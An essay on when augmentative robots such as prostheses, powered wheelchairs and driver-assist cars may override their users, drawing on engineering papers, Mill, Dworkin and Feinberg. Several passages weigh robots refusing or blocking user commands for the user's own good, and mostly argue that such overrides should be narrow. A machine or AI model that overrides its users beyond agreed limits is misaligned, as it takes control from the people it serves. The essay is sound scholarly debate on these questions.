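# When a Robot May Override Its User: Transparent Control as the Default and Its Exceptions

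## What transparent control of a robot means

An augmentative robot carries out the intentions of one person, the user, who wears or steers it. Examples include powered prosthetic limbs, motorised exoskeletons, powered wheelchairs, robot arms mounted on wheelchairs, surgical robots that a surgeon moves from a console, and cars that do part of the driving. In *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots*, Guptasarma and Kennedy (2023), two mechanical engineers at Stanford University, proposed that such a robot should do only what the user commands, as long as the user has the information and the time to respond. This kind of control is transparent, meaning that nothing is lost between the user's intention and the robot's movement, or between the surroundings and the user. Few real devices come close to this, and most of the hard questions about when a robot may act against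 its user arise from that shortfall.

### Tools, augmentative robots and autonomous helpers

Guptasarma and Kennedy start from a standard of the IEEE, an engineering association, that defines a robot as both a device (an artifact that serves as an instrument) and an agent (something that can act on its own and change the world). A tool such as a screwdriver is only a device, and it does what a skilled user makes it do. An autonomous helper, such as a care robot that fetches things around a flat, chooses its own actions, and human input informs those choices without controlling them. An augmentative robot also has a program that can select movements, but the user should remain the one who acts, and they write that using a good one feels like using a tool.

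They distinguish a robot from a tool by whether its control loop includes programmable computation. A prosthetic hook is therefore a tool, while even a primitive myoelectric hand, which uses the electrical activity of muscles to control its motors, is a robot. A bicycle is a tool, and a car with an electronic engine management system is a robot even when a person does all the driving. This definition is broad, since a computer that only meters fuel gives nobody a reason to worry about it overriding the driver. That worry begins once the program can change where the machine goes.

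Robots worn on the body do not all belong to the same class. *Principles of human movement augmentation* (Eden, Bräcklein and colleagues, 2022) reviews extra robotic arms, fingers and legs, some of which move without any direct command from the wearer, for instance to support overhead assembly work. Such an arm is closer to a helper than to a limb, although it is attached to the user's body. A third arm that the user steers with a foot is fully augmentative.

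Guptasarma and Kennedy, in a footnote, reserve the word "assistive" for a robot that people perceive as an independent helper, but most of the field uses it more broadly. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) count wheelchair-mounted arms and rehabilitation exoskeletons among assistive robots. The arm in their own experiment, which a person steers with a game controller, is assistive in their usage but augmentative in Guptasarma and Kennedy's. Anyone comparing papers therefore has to check who controls the robot before relying on the label.

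Augmentative robots also differ in how people use them. Some are part of daily life, and others serve for a single procedure such as an operation or a drive. Guptasarma and Kennedy trace this difference largely to the built environment, since engineers design roads for cars, whereas a room may have no space for a wheelchair to turn. They give more weight to the user's feeling of control and psychological well-being in a robot for daily life, while for a procedure it may be enough to guarantee safety and put performance first. The same exoskeleton can belong to either group, depending on whether its wearer uses it to get around every day or to climb mountains.

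### The control loop in four steps

On this account, every augmentative robot has four functions: it takes input from the human, acts on the environment, perceives the environment, and gives feedback to the human. One example is a powered wheelchair that has a joystick and distance sensors and is going through a doorway. Another is a myoelectric hand that has pressure sensors in its fingertips and is about to pick up a paper cup.

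The wheelchair's human input is the tilt of the joystick, which gives a direction and a speed. For the hand, electrodes on the forearm register muscle activity, and a program translates the signal into a command to close. Other devices read signals from the brain, or the movement of a foot or the tongue. The action is the turning of the wheels or the closing of the fingers. For perception, the wheelchair's sensors measure the gap to the door frame, and sensors in the hand's fingertips measure how hard they press on the cup. Feedback, the last step, informs the user of the result, and the user adjusts the next command. The wheelchair user gets most of this feedback directly, by looking and by feeling the chair move. The user of the hand can see the fingers around the cup but cannot feel them, so the device has to supply the missing sensation, for instance by pressing on another part of the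 body.

Eden and colleagues describe extra limbs with three components: a command interface, the limb itself, and feedback devices. Guptasarma and Kennedy list perception separately, a distinction that is important for the question of overriding. A wheelchair with a rear sensor can detect a step that its user has not seen. The data can go to the user as a warning or straight to the motors. In the second case, the wheelchair responds without the user's input, and the user finds out afterwards.

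### Transparency of action and of perception

Guptasarma and Kennedy define transparency as "the transmission of information without degradation", and they apply the definition to information passing in both directions between user and robot. Transparency of action requires that the user can convey an intention to the robot and predict what it will do in response. A prosthetic hand fails the first requirement if it crushes a cup its user meant to hold lightly, and the second if it suddenly chooses an unfamiliar grip, even if the grip holds.

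Transparency of perception means that the state of the surroundings reaches the user with as much fidelity as possible. Later, the same paper sets a stronger requirement, that the user must be aware of all aspects of the situation that might influence the decision. A camera can meet the first requirement but not the second if it sends the driver of a remote vehicle a flawless picture that doesn't show a person standing behind the vehicle. The rule about overriding needs the stronger version, which is harder to verify because nobody can list beforehand everything that might bear on a decision. More signal is not always better. Guptasarma and Kennedy would have a prosthetic hand convey pressure to its user, but only up to the point where it hurts.

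Improving one part of transparency of action can worsen the other. One improvement they list is a prosthesis that identifies an object by camera and plans the grasp itself. This helps because less of the user's intention is lost in a poor muscle signal. But the robot now works from a guess about that intention, and the user has to predict the guess.

Belsare and colleagues tested a remedy for this. Twenty-five people from a university campus used a game controller to steer a seven-jointed arm, putting groceries on shelves and sorting recycling, while a program inferred which object they wanted and helped them reach it. Only the information they received about the program's current guess varied. When a screen or a voice disclosed the guess, the guesses matched the participants' real goals better and the participants made fewer corrections. Disclosing every candidate with its probability did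 not consistently improve the match or the participants' trust any further. On the simpler shelving task, 52 per cent liked the full visual display best, but on the more cluttered sorting task, 48 per cent preferred a single box around the likely target and only 16 per cent preferred the full display. So a modest amount of information can restore much of the predictability that guessing takes away, at least for users and controls like these.

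### Two other uses of the word

Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, call transparency a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that carries many meanings. Two of these meanings are easy to confuse with the ones above.

Engineers use the word for a measure of how closely the forces and motions that a person feels match those of the real task. In teleoperation, where a person moves a distant robot through a handle or a worn device, the yardstick is mechanical impedance, which is the resistance that an object puts up to movement:

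Z = F / v

Here F is the force and v the velocity. A brick wall has a very high impedance and a sponge a low one. According to *Dynamical issues in interactive representation of physical objects* (2010), a teleoperation system is transparent if the impedance at the operator's hand equals the impedance of the remote object, Z(felt) = Z(object). *Design and Experimental Validation of Sensorless 4-Channel Bilateral Teleoperation for Low-Cost Manipulators* (2025) treats the difference between these impedances as an error that the controller should make small. In the handbook chapter *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016) describe the ideal less formally, saying that the operator forgets there is a machine in between.

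Ideally, the wearer of an exoskeleton does not notice it. In *Assessing Transparency of Robots, Exoskeletons, and Assistive Devices*, Moscatelli, Brambilla and colleagues (2025) write that full transparency requires zero force between device and body, and movements that closely match those made without the device. They consider this unachievable because nobody can fully predict human movement. Their systematic review found 20 studies that measured transparency, but in such different ways that the results are hard to compare. Some researchers recorded forces, others compared the path and speed of movements with and without the device, and only six studies looked at the wearer's muscle activity or motor control. None of the 20 included patients, although many of the devices were designed for rehabilitation.

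This engineering measure can differ completely from transparency in Guptasarma and Kennedy's sense. An exoskeleton that exerts no force on its wearer gives no help, and Moscatelli and colleagues point out that assistance deliberately compromises transparency in the engineering sense. In Guptasarma and Kennedy's sense, an exoskeleton can push with any amount of force and remain transparent, as long as it pushes where the wearer wants to go and the wearer can predict that it will.

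In the other common use of the term, a robot is transparent if people can find out how and why it arrived at an action, for example from a spoken account or from a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Such records help establish what happened in an accident, but they do not give the user control. If a wheelchair stops short of a doorway and displays a complete and truthful reason, the user is still left in the corridor. The two uses overlap when an explanation comes early enough for the user to predict the robot's next movement, as in the experiment by Belsare and colleagues.

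### Why full transparency is rare

The most basic obstacle is that a person can give only a few signals at a time. A two-axis joystick gives two numbers. Belsare and colleagues used two joysticks to control three directions of movement, but the arm had seven joints, so a program had to determine the rest of its motion. Muscle signals are both few and noisy. Limb loss nearer the shoulder leaves more movement to replace, but Guptasarma and Kennedy report that more users with such loss prefer a passive prosthesis without motors, largely because myoelectric ones, which use muscle signals, are so hard to control. Brain signals are difficult to decode, which adds further delay and noise.

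Touch is the weak point in what a robot sends back to its user. In 2001, a surgeon in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, the first transatlantic operation of its kind. The robot returned no forces, and the surgeon worked by sight.

Distance between the operator and the robot adds delay, and Niemeyer and colleagues give two examples from space. In 1993, an arm aboard the Space Shuttle Columbia responded to commands from the ground after six to seven seconds, which ruled out force feedback. A later arm on the International Space Station used a direct radio link, which kept the delay to about 20 milliseconds, and the operator could feel the contact forces well.

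Delay can make a teleoperation system unstable. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) defines a stable system as one whose positions and velocities stay within bounds as long as the operator's forces do. Suppose the operator pushes a remote arm against a wall. The contact force reaches the handle late, when the hand has already pushed further, so the handle pushes the hand back too hard and the remote arm loses contact. The operator feels the loss of contact late too and pushes forward again, and the arm begins to hammer on the wall.

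Engineers have treated stability and transparency as a pair at least since Lawrence (1993), in *Stability and Transparency in Bilateral Teleoperation*, and the two conflict. To make the remote wall feel hard, the controller must respond strongly to small differences between the handle and the remote arm. Strong responses are exactly what feeds the hammering: higher gains raise transparency and shrink the margin of stability. Slow sampling has a similar effect. *Delay Bound Relaxation with Deep Learning-based Haptic Estimation for Tactile Internet* (2025) gives the greatest stiffness that a simulated spring and damper can display as

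k_max = b / T_s

where b is the damping and T_s the time between two updates. This is why force feedback usually runs at 1,000 updates a second. At 100 updates, with the same damping, the hardest surface the operator could feel would be a tenth as stiff.

According to *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (2024), even a small delay can destabilise an otherwise stable system, and remedies can reduce accuracy and transparency. The usual remedy is passivity, meaning that the link between operator and robot never gives out more energy than it took in. *Wave variables*, which encode force and velocity together before transmission, ensure this even under a constant delay. In the method as *Beyond Wave Variables* (2025) describes it, engineers must still tune controllers to balance stability against transparency for a given delay.

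*Stability Boundaries and Motor Performance in Delayed Robot-Mediated Dyadic Interactions* (2025) reports how delay affected people's performance when robots linked them in pairs during a tracking task. With a stiff link of 142 newtons per metre, novices' errors grew with each increase in delay, from 84 to 167 to 334 milliseconds, to the point where they could do worse than alone. A link half as stiff gave them no significant benefit even without delay.

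Better controllers have increased the transparency that a stable system can provide. In *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Manipulators with Enhanced Transparency*, Hejrati, Mustalahti and Mattila (2025) let operators steer a full-size hydraulic arm by wearing an exoskeleton. The system tracked motion and force precisely at delays of up to 150 milliseconds. They still describe combining high stability with high transparency as the field's central challenge.

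Sometimes a robot must give up some transparency to keep the object it handles stable. In *Trading Transparency for Stability*, Zhou and Li (2026) had five operators open the doors of cabinets that stood loose on a support. Pulling too hard makes a cabinet slide or tip, and an operator watching through the robot's camera may not notice. Their program reduces the pull only when it nears the limit of what the cabinet can withstand, and only then does the force the operator feels differ from the true force. They also prove that no filter that reacts only to the present command could keep the cabinet still with less loss of transparency, because friction cannot be observed until the cabinet moves. A faster link would not remove this loss, since the information about friction would still be missing.

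Stability and transparency conflict only in augmentative robots that send forces back to the user. A wheelchair with an ordinary joystick sends none, and its problems are the few signals it receives and what the user cannot see. In both cases, a program has to make up for what is lost in the channel between user and robot. Guptasarma and Kennedy conclude that partial autonomy is often indispensable for smooth control, and add that it puts the user's sense of control at risk.

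### Override, shared control and the sense of agency

Niemeyer and colleagues place teleoperation systems on a spectrum from direct to supervisory control. In direct control, the user produces every movement without automated help. In supervisory control, the user sets a goal and the robot works out how to reach it. Mars rovers work this way because signals take minutes to reach them. In shared control, which lies between these, the user's command and the robot's own controller together determine the movement, often as a weighted mixture.

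In an override, by contrast, the robot acts against the user's current command, or without one. Much shared control involves no override, because the robot only controls joints that the user has left open. The definition refers to the user's command rather than the user's intention because the robot receives the command but can only estimate the intention. Strictly speaking, then, a surgical robot that filters out the tremor of the surgeon's hand overrides the surgeon many times a minute, because the instrument departs from the movement the hand actually made. Surgeons presumably welcome this, so an override does not in itself wrong the user.

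Whether the user still feels in charge is a separate matter. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action and its effects the sense of agency. *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* (Cornelio, Haggard and colleagues, 2022) names three conditions for it: a person intends an outcome, voluntarily makes the corresponding movement, and the outcome occurs. According to an influential theory, the brain predicts the sensory result of each movement and compares it with the actual result; a match produces the feeling of agency and a mismatch weakens it. Late feedback and unexpected corrections by a robot produce mismatches.

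Feeling in control is not reliable evidence of control, though. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) gives the example of the buttons at pedestrian crossings in New York. Most of them do nothing because the lights run on timers, but few of the people who press them notice. This complicates Guptasarma and Kennedy's definition of an augmentative robot, which depends partly on the user's experience of being in control, because a robot could in principle produce that experience while following its own plan. Their conditions for transparency are a better safeguard than the feeling, since they concern what passes between user and machine.

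Researchers measure the sense of agency mainly in two ways: indirectly, through by-products of voluntary action, and directly, through questionnaires or ratings. The most widely used indirect measure is *intentional binding*. A participant presses a key, a tone follows, and the participant judges when each happened. If the press was voluntary, the two seem closer together in time than they were. Another by-product is that sensations people cause themselves feel weaker, which is why people can't tickle themselves. Moore warns that answers to direct questions can reflect what participants think the experimenter wants to hear, and that people barely notice the sense of agency while they act.

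Neither method suits continuous tasks such as steering a wheelchair through a building or cooking with a prosthetic hand. Binding needs one distinct action followed shortly by one distinct effect, but in these tasks actions and effects run together. With a questionnaire at the end, users have to summarize hundreds of small corrections, most of which they have forgotten or never noticed. Guptasarma and Kennedy concede that robotics has to rely on such conscious reports, despite their bias, and that quantitative evaluation is based heavily on speed and accuracy. Speed and accuracy can improve while the user contributes less to the movement; a wheelchair that drives itself through every doorway would do well on both without any steering from the user.

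## The default rule and the argument for its exceptions

Guptasarma and Kennedy propose that a robot must obey its user as long as the user can easily take the action they wish to take and is aware of everything that might influence the decision. They shorten these two criteria to "information and time". A wheelchair that steers itself through every doorway would break this rule, because it takes over even from a user who could have managed alone. When either criterion fails, Guptasarma and Kennedy see a need for autonomous action "in accordance with ethical axioms".

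The rule forbids some overrides and requires others. A designer breaks it by building a car that brakes against the will of a driver who has seen everything and has time to act, or a car that does nothing when a cyclist appears too late for the driver to react.

Taken literally, the awareness criterion would let a robot override its user whenever the user was unaware of something relevant. That is almost always the case, so very little of the default would remain. Guptasarma and Kennedy's own examples of overriding are much narrower, involving a collision, an injury to the operator, or a surgical instrument that slips. A workable criterion would cover only facts that bear on a serious harm.

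### The missing third condition

Guptasarma and Kennedy's criteria contain three conditions: information, time and means. Their shortened version, information and time, omits the third, but being able to take an action easily requires means as well as time. A wheelchair user whose hand has slipped off the joystick may see the top of a staircase ahead and have ten seconds to spare, yet be unable to stop. The wearer of a myoelectric hand may know when to let go of a hot dish, but the hand stays shut because the electrodes have shifted on damp skin. These users lack the means to carry out their intention, because of either their body or the interface.

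A user who lacks the means to act has usually already decided what to do, so the robot should carry out that decision rather than replace it with what the designer considers safe. The filter that removes a surgeon's tremor supplies such means, because neither more time nor more information would steady the surgeon's hand. Guptasarma and Kennedy instead treat the filter as a response to unreliable input on a short time scale.

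The same condition explains another of their examples, a powered wheelchair that blends its own steering with the user's to make obstacles and doorways easier to navigate. They present this as a deliberate reduction of transparency. A person approaching a doorway can normally see it and has time to steer, so the blending would break the rule under the test of information and time. It is defensible if the joystick is too coarse for the gap or the user has asked for help.

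| Situation | Example | What the robot should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, time and means present | A wheelchair user sees a narrow doorway and steers towards it | Follow the command | The command is the best evidence of what the user wants |
| Time, but no information | A wheelchair user reverses slowly towards an unseen step | Warn the user and make it easy to stop | Once informed, the user can decide |
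| No time | A cyclist swerves in front of a car, too late for the driver to brake | Take the protective action, then return control | The driver would presumably have wanted it |
| Means lacking | A surgeon's hand trembles | Carry out the intention the user already has | The user has decided but cannot execute the decision |
| Routine task that the user has delegated | One prosthetic hand moves by itself during a two-handed task | Do the task, and let the user take over at any moment | The user has chosen this arrangement |

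Delegated tasks differ from the other exceptions because the user could do the whole task but would rather not. Guptasarma and Kennedy compare these tasks to skills that people have practised until they no longer think about them. The robot acts without a current command, but the user has actually agreed to this, so nobody has to guess what the user would have wanted.

### When the user has time but not information

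Guptasarma and Kennedy are inconsistent about users who have time to respond but do not know about a danger. They first write that the robot should act autonomously when either criterion fails, which they liken to a reflex. Later they write that when the user may be expected to respond, the robot should provide an easy way to choose the safe action and a good understanding of the surroundings. Their example is a car that alerts a reversing driver to an obstacle. They assume that the driver lacked only the information and, once alerted, can act on it and is responsible for doing so. But this driver fails the awareness criterion, so under their first statement the car should brake by itself.

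The simpler reading is that the later passage corrects the earlier one. When the user lacks information, the robot must provide it. Only a lack of time, or of any way to convey the information, can justify moving the machine against the command. Counting a warning as an autonomous action, since nobody commanded it, would save the general statement, but it doesn't fit the comparison with reflexes. A reflex pulls the hand off the stove before the person has felt any pain, leaving nothing to decide.

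### The argument from the user's presumed wish

Guptasarma and Kennedy justify overrides by what the user would have wanted. They write that the device must be able to act on the assumption that its operator cannot perform the safe action but "upon conscious reflection, would have wished it to be performed". With the steps they leave implicit, the argument runs as follows:

1. An augmentative robot should carry out its user's will.
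2. The user's current command is normally the best evidence of that will.
3. A user who has had no time to respond to a danger gave the current command without taking the danger into account, so the command is no reliable sign of what they want now.
4. On reflection, the user would have wanted the safe action.
5. The user cannot perform the safe action in time.
6. The robot therefore carries out the user's will by performing the safe action, even against the command.

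This makes the override a kind of obedience. The designer claims only that the user's signal temporarily differs from what the user wants, not to know better than the user what is worth wanting. The argument is therefore attractive for a machine that is supposed to feel like part of the body. But it depends on a guess about what one particular person wants. Guptasarma and Kennedy acknowledge this when they discuss research on automatic braking to avoid cyclists, which assumes that the driver does not mean to hit one.

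The guess is nearly always right for collisions but much less reliable for smaller matters. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), people used a robot arm with a fork to get food from a plate. Many of them disliked the fully autonomous mode because they could not choose the item. One called it the fastest and easiest, but complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

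The six steps also justify too much. In *Designing a Guardian Angel* (Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, 2018), a simulated car overrode each of 24 drivers twice. On one route, a police car sped across a junction just as the driver pulled out, and the automation braked and steered slightly left. On the other, the experimenters asked the driver to take a photograph and write a message to a friend. All 24 drivers missed the final turning, and the car braked hard at the last possible moment and made the turn to save them a detour.

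The argument applies equally to the detour and the police car. In the detour case, the driver was trying to reach the town, had not seen the sign, could no longer make the turn unaided, and might well have approved afterwards. But braking hard is out of proportion to the few minutes it would save. Guptasarma and Kennedy avoid this result by confining the override to a risk of sudden harm, but that limit does not follow from the user's presumed wish. It needs the further premise that the harm must be serious enough to outweigh the harm of overriding a user whose wishes the designer has guessed wrongly.

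Their comparison with reflexes supports their argument less than it seems to. They write that reflexes keep fast behaviour consistent with a person's desire to protect themselves and others. Reflexes are fast and belong to the person's own body, which is a good reason to think that a machine can act without a command and still feel like a limb. But a person who lets go of a hot pan by reflex may drop it on a child's foot. Reflexes happen regardless of what the person would want after thinking about it, so the comparison cannot show that a robot's fast response is the one its user would have chosen.

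### Mill's unsafe bridge

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave a similar justification for stopping a person by force. Guptasarma and Kennedy do not mention him, but the comparison shows a weakness in how they state the rule. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill imagines someone about to cross a bridge that others have found to be unsafe. Mill argues that if there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because a free person is one who can do what he wants, and this man has no wish to end up in the water.

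The man's steps towards the bridge correspond to the user's command. He does not know where they lead, so they do not express a wish to go there. Mill allows stopping him only if he does not know of the danger *and* there is no time to tell him. Guptasarma and Kennedy write that the failure of *either* criterion is enough to justify an override. Requiring both would resolve their difficulty with the reversing driver, because when there is time to warn an ignorant person, one can shout instead of intervening.

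Emergency braking covers two situations. In one, the machine acts for a driver who has not noticed the danger. In the other, the driver has seen the cyclist and decided to brake but cannot do it soon enough, and the machine carries out that decision faster. The presumption is much weaker in the second situation, since the driver's foot may already be moving towards the brake. The bridge example has no real counterpart to this. The closest would be a man who has noticed the rotten planks and is trying to step back but has lost his balance. Whoever pulls him to safety is helping him do what he has already decided to do.

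Mill adds a restriction that is awkward for robots. Where there is "not a certainty, but only a danger of mischief", only the person at risk can judge whether their motive justifies it, so others should only warn them. He exempts only children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to use their full judgement.

A robot is almost never certain. Its program estimates where a cyclist will be in one second, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. If Mill's restriction applied to every uncertain danger, it would prohibit most emergency braking. But Mill tells the bystander to warn the man, which assumes there is time for a warning. He leaves open what to do when the danger is uncertain and there is no time to warn, as is usually the case in emergency braking.

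His reason for the restriction is that the person should judge, because only they know what the risk is worth to them. A wheelchair athlete who takes a bend on one wheel has made that judgement, but a driver who has not seen the cyclist has made no decision for the program to overrule. This suggests that the restriction should protect users who have accepted a risk, and should carry little weight when a user does not know the risk exists. How probable the harm must be before the program acts is a separate question.

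The exemption for "absorption" also needs a narrow reading. Maurer and colleagues would let the car take over from a driver who is asleep, unfit or distracted. Sleep prevents people from using their judgement, but a person threading a needle with a prosthetic hand is absorbed because they are judging every movement. If any kind of absorption counted, a robot could override its user when the user was concentrating hardest.

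### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill's case has become the standard example in the philosophy of paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, it happens without that person's consent, and its only reason is that person's good. By this definition, many overrides are not paternalistic. A car that brakes for a cyclist protects the cyclist, and a tremor filter that the surgeon has agreed to protects the patient. The dispute about paternalism concerns robots that override a command to protect the user who gave it.

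Dworkin explains soft paternalism with a variation on the bridge example. A man about to cross the damaged bridge speaks only Japanese, and nobody present can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but would let him go on if he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself. A hard paternalist thinks that one may sometimes stop him even then. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, an extract from C. L. Ten's book on Mill, attributes the soft view to Mill and calls it "weak paternalism". Dworkin instead uses that term for interfering with the means people choose when those means would defeat their own ends.

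Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher who worked out the soft position in most detail, made it depend on how voluntary a choice is. According to Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, a choice can fall short of being voluntary through coercion, a mistake about relevant facts, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning or a lack of careful thought. Someone who sprinkles white poison on their food, believing it is salt, has not chosen to eat poison. Feinberg requires only that a choice be voluntary enough, and the standard rises as the harm becomes greater and harder to reverse.

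Feinberg wrote about criminal law, but robots call for more caution because they can make an action physically impossible. People can still ride without a helmet where the law forbids it and accept the penalty, but a wheelchair user can't drive on once the motor is locked.

The soft view is nevertheless easy to design for. If a wheelchair user reverses towards a 15-centimetre step, the chair stops and indicates the step on a screen or by voice. If the user then repeats the command, the chair obeys. Under Feinberg's sliding standard, the user would not have to confirm a command that risks only a scraped wheel, but would have to give a deliberate second command before a drop that could break their neck. The stop should last only as long as it takes to inform the user, because it is justified only as a way to find out whether they know about the danger.

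This procedure also spares the designer the hard problem of inferring what the user knows and intends. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents that refuse commands, notes that assessing risk accurately requires a model of the human's intent and knowledge. A distance sensor can measure a step but not whether the user remembers it from yesterday. When the chair stops and displays what it has detected, the user's reply determines whether it continues.

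Stopping to consult the user works only where stopping is harmless. An exoskeleton that froze in mid-stride would topple its wearer, and a car that stopped on a motorway to consult its driver would cause the accident it was meant to prevent. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a way to gain time. It treats the robot as a teammate, modelled on the guide dog that refuses to step into traffic. Its procedure ends in mediation, in which the robot proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command. For example, if a guide robot finds that the next turn is safe but the route leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage, it can propose another route while there is still plenty of time to discuss it. An augmentative robot should leave the choice of route to its user, but it can also warn early.

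The user's later approval or disapproval does not settle whether an override was right. Ten discusses a man who condemns the people who pulled him off the bridge. They were justified as long as they did not know he would object, but now that they know, they may not stop him again. For the same reason, a wheelchair should not keep stopping at the same kerb every morning when its user confirms the command each time. Conversely, Arneson points out about Feinberg's view that later approval does not justify stopping a choice that was voluntary when the person made it. In Guptasarma and Kennedy's argument, "upon conscious reflection" must therefore refer to what the user would want now, with the facts in view, rather than to a prediction that they will be grateful later.

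Designers can still learn what most users want from questionnaires after a trial, but the best evidence is an agreement made in advance. Dworkin describes a justification of paternalism based on the interferences people would accept if they had suitable knowledge and motives. Someone buying a wheelchair can actually accept or refuse them. Feinberg, as Arneson reads him, allows people to bind their future selves in this way. Many users would probably choose fewer interventions than engineers expect. According to *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance* (2018), studies generally show that users of assistive devices prefer to keep as much control as possible.

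### A user who knowingly accepts a risk

Some people want the risk. Santa Clara University's article *For Your Own Good* mentions a hang-glider pilot who refuses safety devices because they spoil the feeling of flying like a bird. A comparable robot user might be a climber in an exoskeleton who takes a steep route for the view, or a wheelchair user who bumps down a kerb because the ramp is 200 metres away. Both have information, time and means, so the robot must obey them under Guptasarma and Kennedy's rule, and also under soft paternalism.

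Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) agree on this point in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. They say a person should be able to overrule a machine that refuses a command for that person's own safety, but not one that refuses in order to protect others nearby, because those others cannot consent to the risk. Their example of a risk to the user is a surgeon who considers a dangerous approach necessary although the robot refuses it. The example is badly chosen because the surgeon is the user but the danger is to the patient, whose consent to the operation would have to cover it.

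Arneson rejects the soft view. He argues that the loss to a person can be enormous and the interference very slight, and that insisting on the right to choose whatever the consequences is fanaticism. By this argument, a robotic wheelchair should not roll off a railway platform, however often its user repeats the command. In reply to a milder version of the argument, Ten argues that people who call compulsory seat belts a trivial imposition and dangerous mountaineering a worthwhile risk are applying their own values to someone else's life. Similarly, an engineer who walks to work may see no point in letting a wheelchair jump a kerb, even if it saves the user ten minutes every day.

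Ten also observes that people can leave meddling friends but cannot escape interference by the state. Someone who depends on a powered wheelchair cannot escape its program either, which counts strongly in favour of the soft view for devices of daily life. A middle course is possible in the railway platform case. Dworkin notes that people who know they are prone to depression might all agree to a short intervention against suicide, long enough to find out whether they are ill. A chair that blocked the user's command for some minutes and called for help would go beyond the brief stop for information, but the user could have agreed to this beforehand.

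### A user who means to harm someone else

The argument from the presumed wish fails when the user wants the harm. Suppose a driver sees a man he hates on a crossing 200 metres ahead, and accelerates. The driver has all the relevant information, ample time and a working steering wheel. Under Guptasarma and Kennedy's rule, the car must do only what he commands. He would bear the responsibility, but that would not protect the man on the crossing.

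At the last instant, when the driver no longer has time to respond, an automatic brake might save the pedestrian. That would be the right outcome, but the driver's presumed wish cannot justify it, because he does not, on reflection, want the safe action, and his command is strong evidence of what he wants.

The justification for overriding the driver has to be the danger to the pedestrian. Mill's principle against interference covers only conduct that concerns nobody else, and he writes that even a private person who sees someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may intervene to prevent it. Slavkovik and colleagues likewise treat danger to others as a ground for refusal that no user can overrule. Guptasarma and Kennedy mention the protection of others, but they let it guide the robot only after a criterion has failed. To cover the driver, the rule needs an independent exception that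 applies even to a user with information, time and means. This exception is in one respect easier to program than the presumed wish, because the car has to predict where it will be in two seconds but doesn't need to know the driver's motive.

This exception is hard to keep small. Mill warns that harm to others does not always justify interference, and that powers to prevent crime are easier to abuse than powers to punish it, since almost any freedom could make some offence easier. A prosthetic hand that prevented its wearer from striking people would also prevent the wearer from fighting off an attacker with it. People with two biological hands have no such restriction, and it is hard to see why an amputee should have to accept one. A car, by contrast, can kill a bystander in a second, and braking rarely takes away the driver's only defence. The case for an override that the user cannot switch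 off is therefore strong for a vehicle about to hit a pedestrian and weak for an artificial hand.

### Which ethical axioms?

Guptasarma and Kennedy do not list the "ethical axioms" that should govern autonomous action. Their examples suggest that the robot should protect both the user and other people. That is enough for most emergencies, because braking does both, but not for those in which protecting one person endangers another.

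The philosopher Jason Millar devised the best-known case of this kind. A driverless car approaches a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child wanders into its path. The car can drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the occupant. The Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* points out that letting the occupant overrule the car may not help, since there may be no time to do so. Following the occupant's presumed wish doesn't settle what the car should do either, because some occupants would give their life for the child's and others would not.

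Millar concludes, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*, that designers should not always make this choice. For the driver it is effectively an end-of-life decision, so designers should look for ways to let individual drivers make it themselves. His proposal fits Guptasarma and Kennedy's argument, because a real choice made in advance would replace a guess about the user's will. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, finds considerations on both sides. Fixing the outcome in the program may amount to moral paternalism, since it removes choices that users could legitimately make. But it also gives people deliberate control over a moment in which, until now, nobody could decide anything.

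The comparison with end-of-life decisions is only partly apt. A patient who refuses treatment risks their own life, but the driver's setting would also determine whether the child lives, and the child has agreed to nothing. By the reasoning that Slavkovik and colleagues apply to bystanders, a driver might be entitled to choose a setting that hits the wall, but not one that kills the child to avoid it. Yet they argue for a flexible hierarchy, in which the context determines whether the user's safety or the safety of the surroundings comes first. That flexibility may be wise, but it gives engineers few specific rules to program.

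Fatal dilemmas like the tunnel are presumably very rare, but small versions of the same conflict could arise on any pavement. A powered wheelchair that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian's foot may throw its user against the strap. A designer can ask every buyer whether they would rather be bruised than break a stranger's toe, but the stranger also has an interest in the answer.

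## When the user has no time to respond

Lack of time is the least disputed reason for an override and the one that engineers can measure. Guptasarma and Kennedy's comparison with reflexes concerns time scales "too short for conscious consideration", so the quantities to measure are how long the person takes to respond and how long the robot takes.

### How fast people respond

The knee-jerk reflex runs through the spinal cord alone and tightens the thigh muscle within a few hundredths of a second. Keeping one's balance takes longer. In *More isn't always better*, Kim, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) studied ten healthy young adults standing on a platform that suddenly slid backwards. They estimated from each person's movements that a first correction at the ankle came after 107 milliseconds on average, and a second, which involves the cerebral cortex, after 196.

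Deliberate responses are slower still. People waiting for a flash of light take about a quarter of a second to press a button when they see it. A driver surprised by an obstacle often needs more than a second to start braking. Official guidance on warnings of collisions between aircraft allows a pilot five seconds to respond to an instruction, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a contractors' report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

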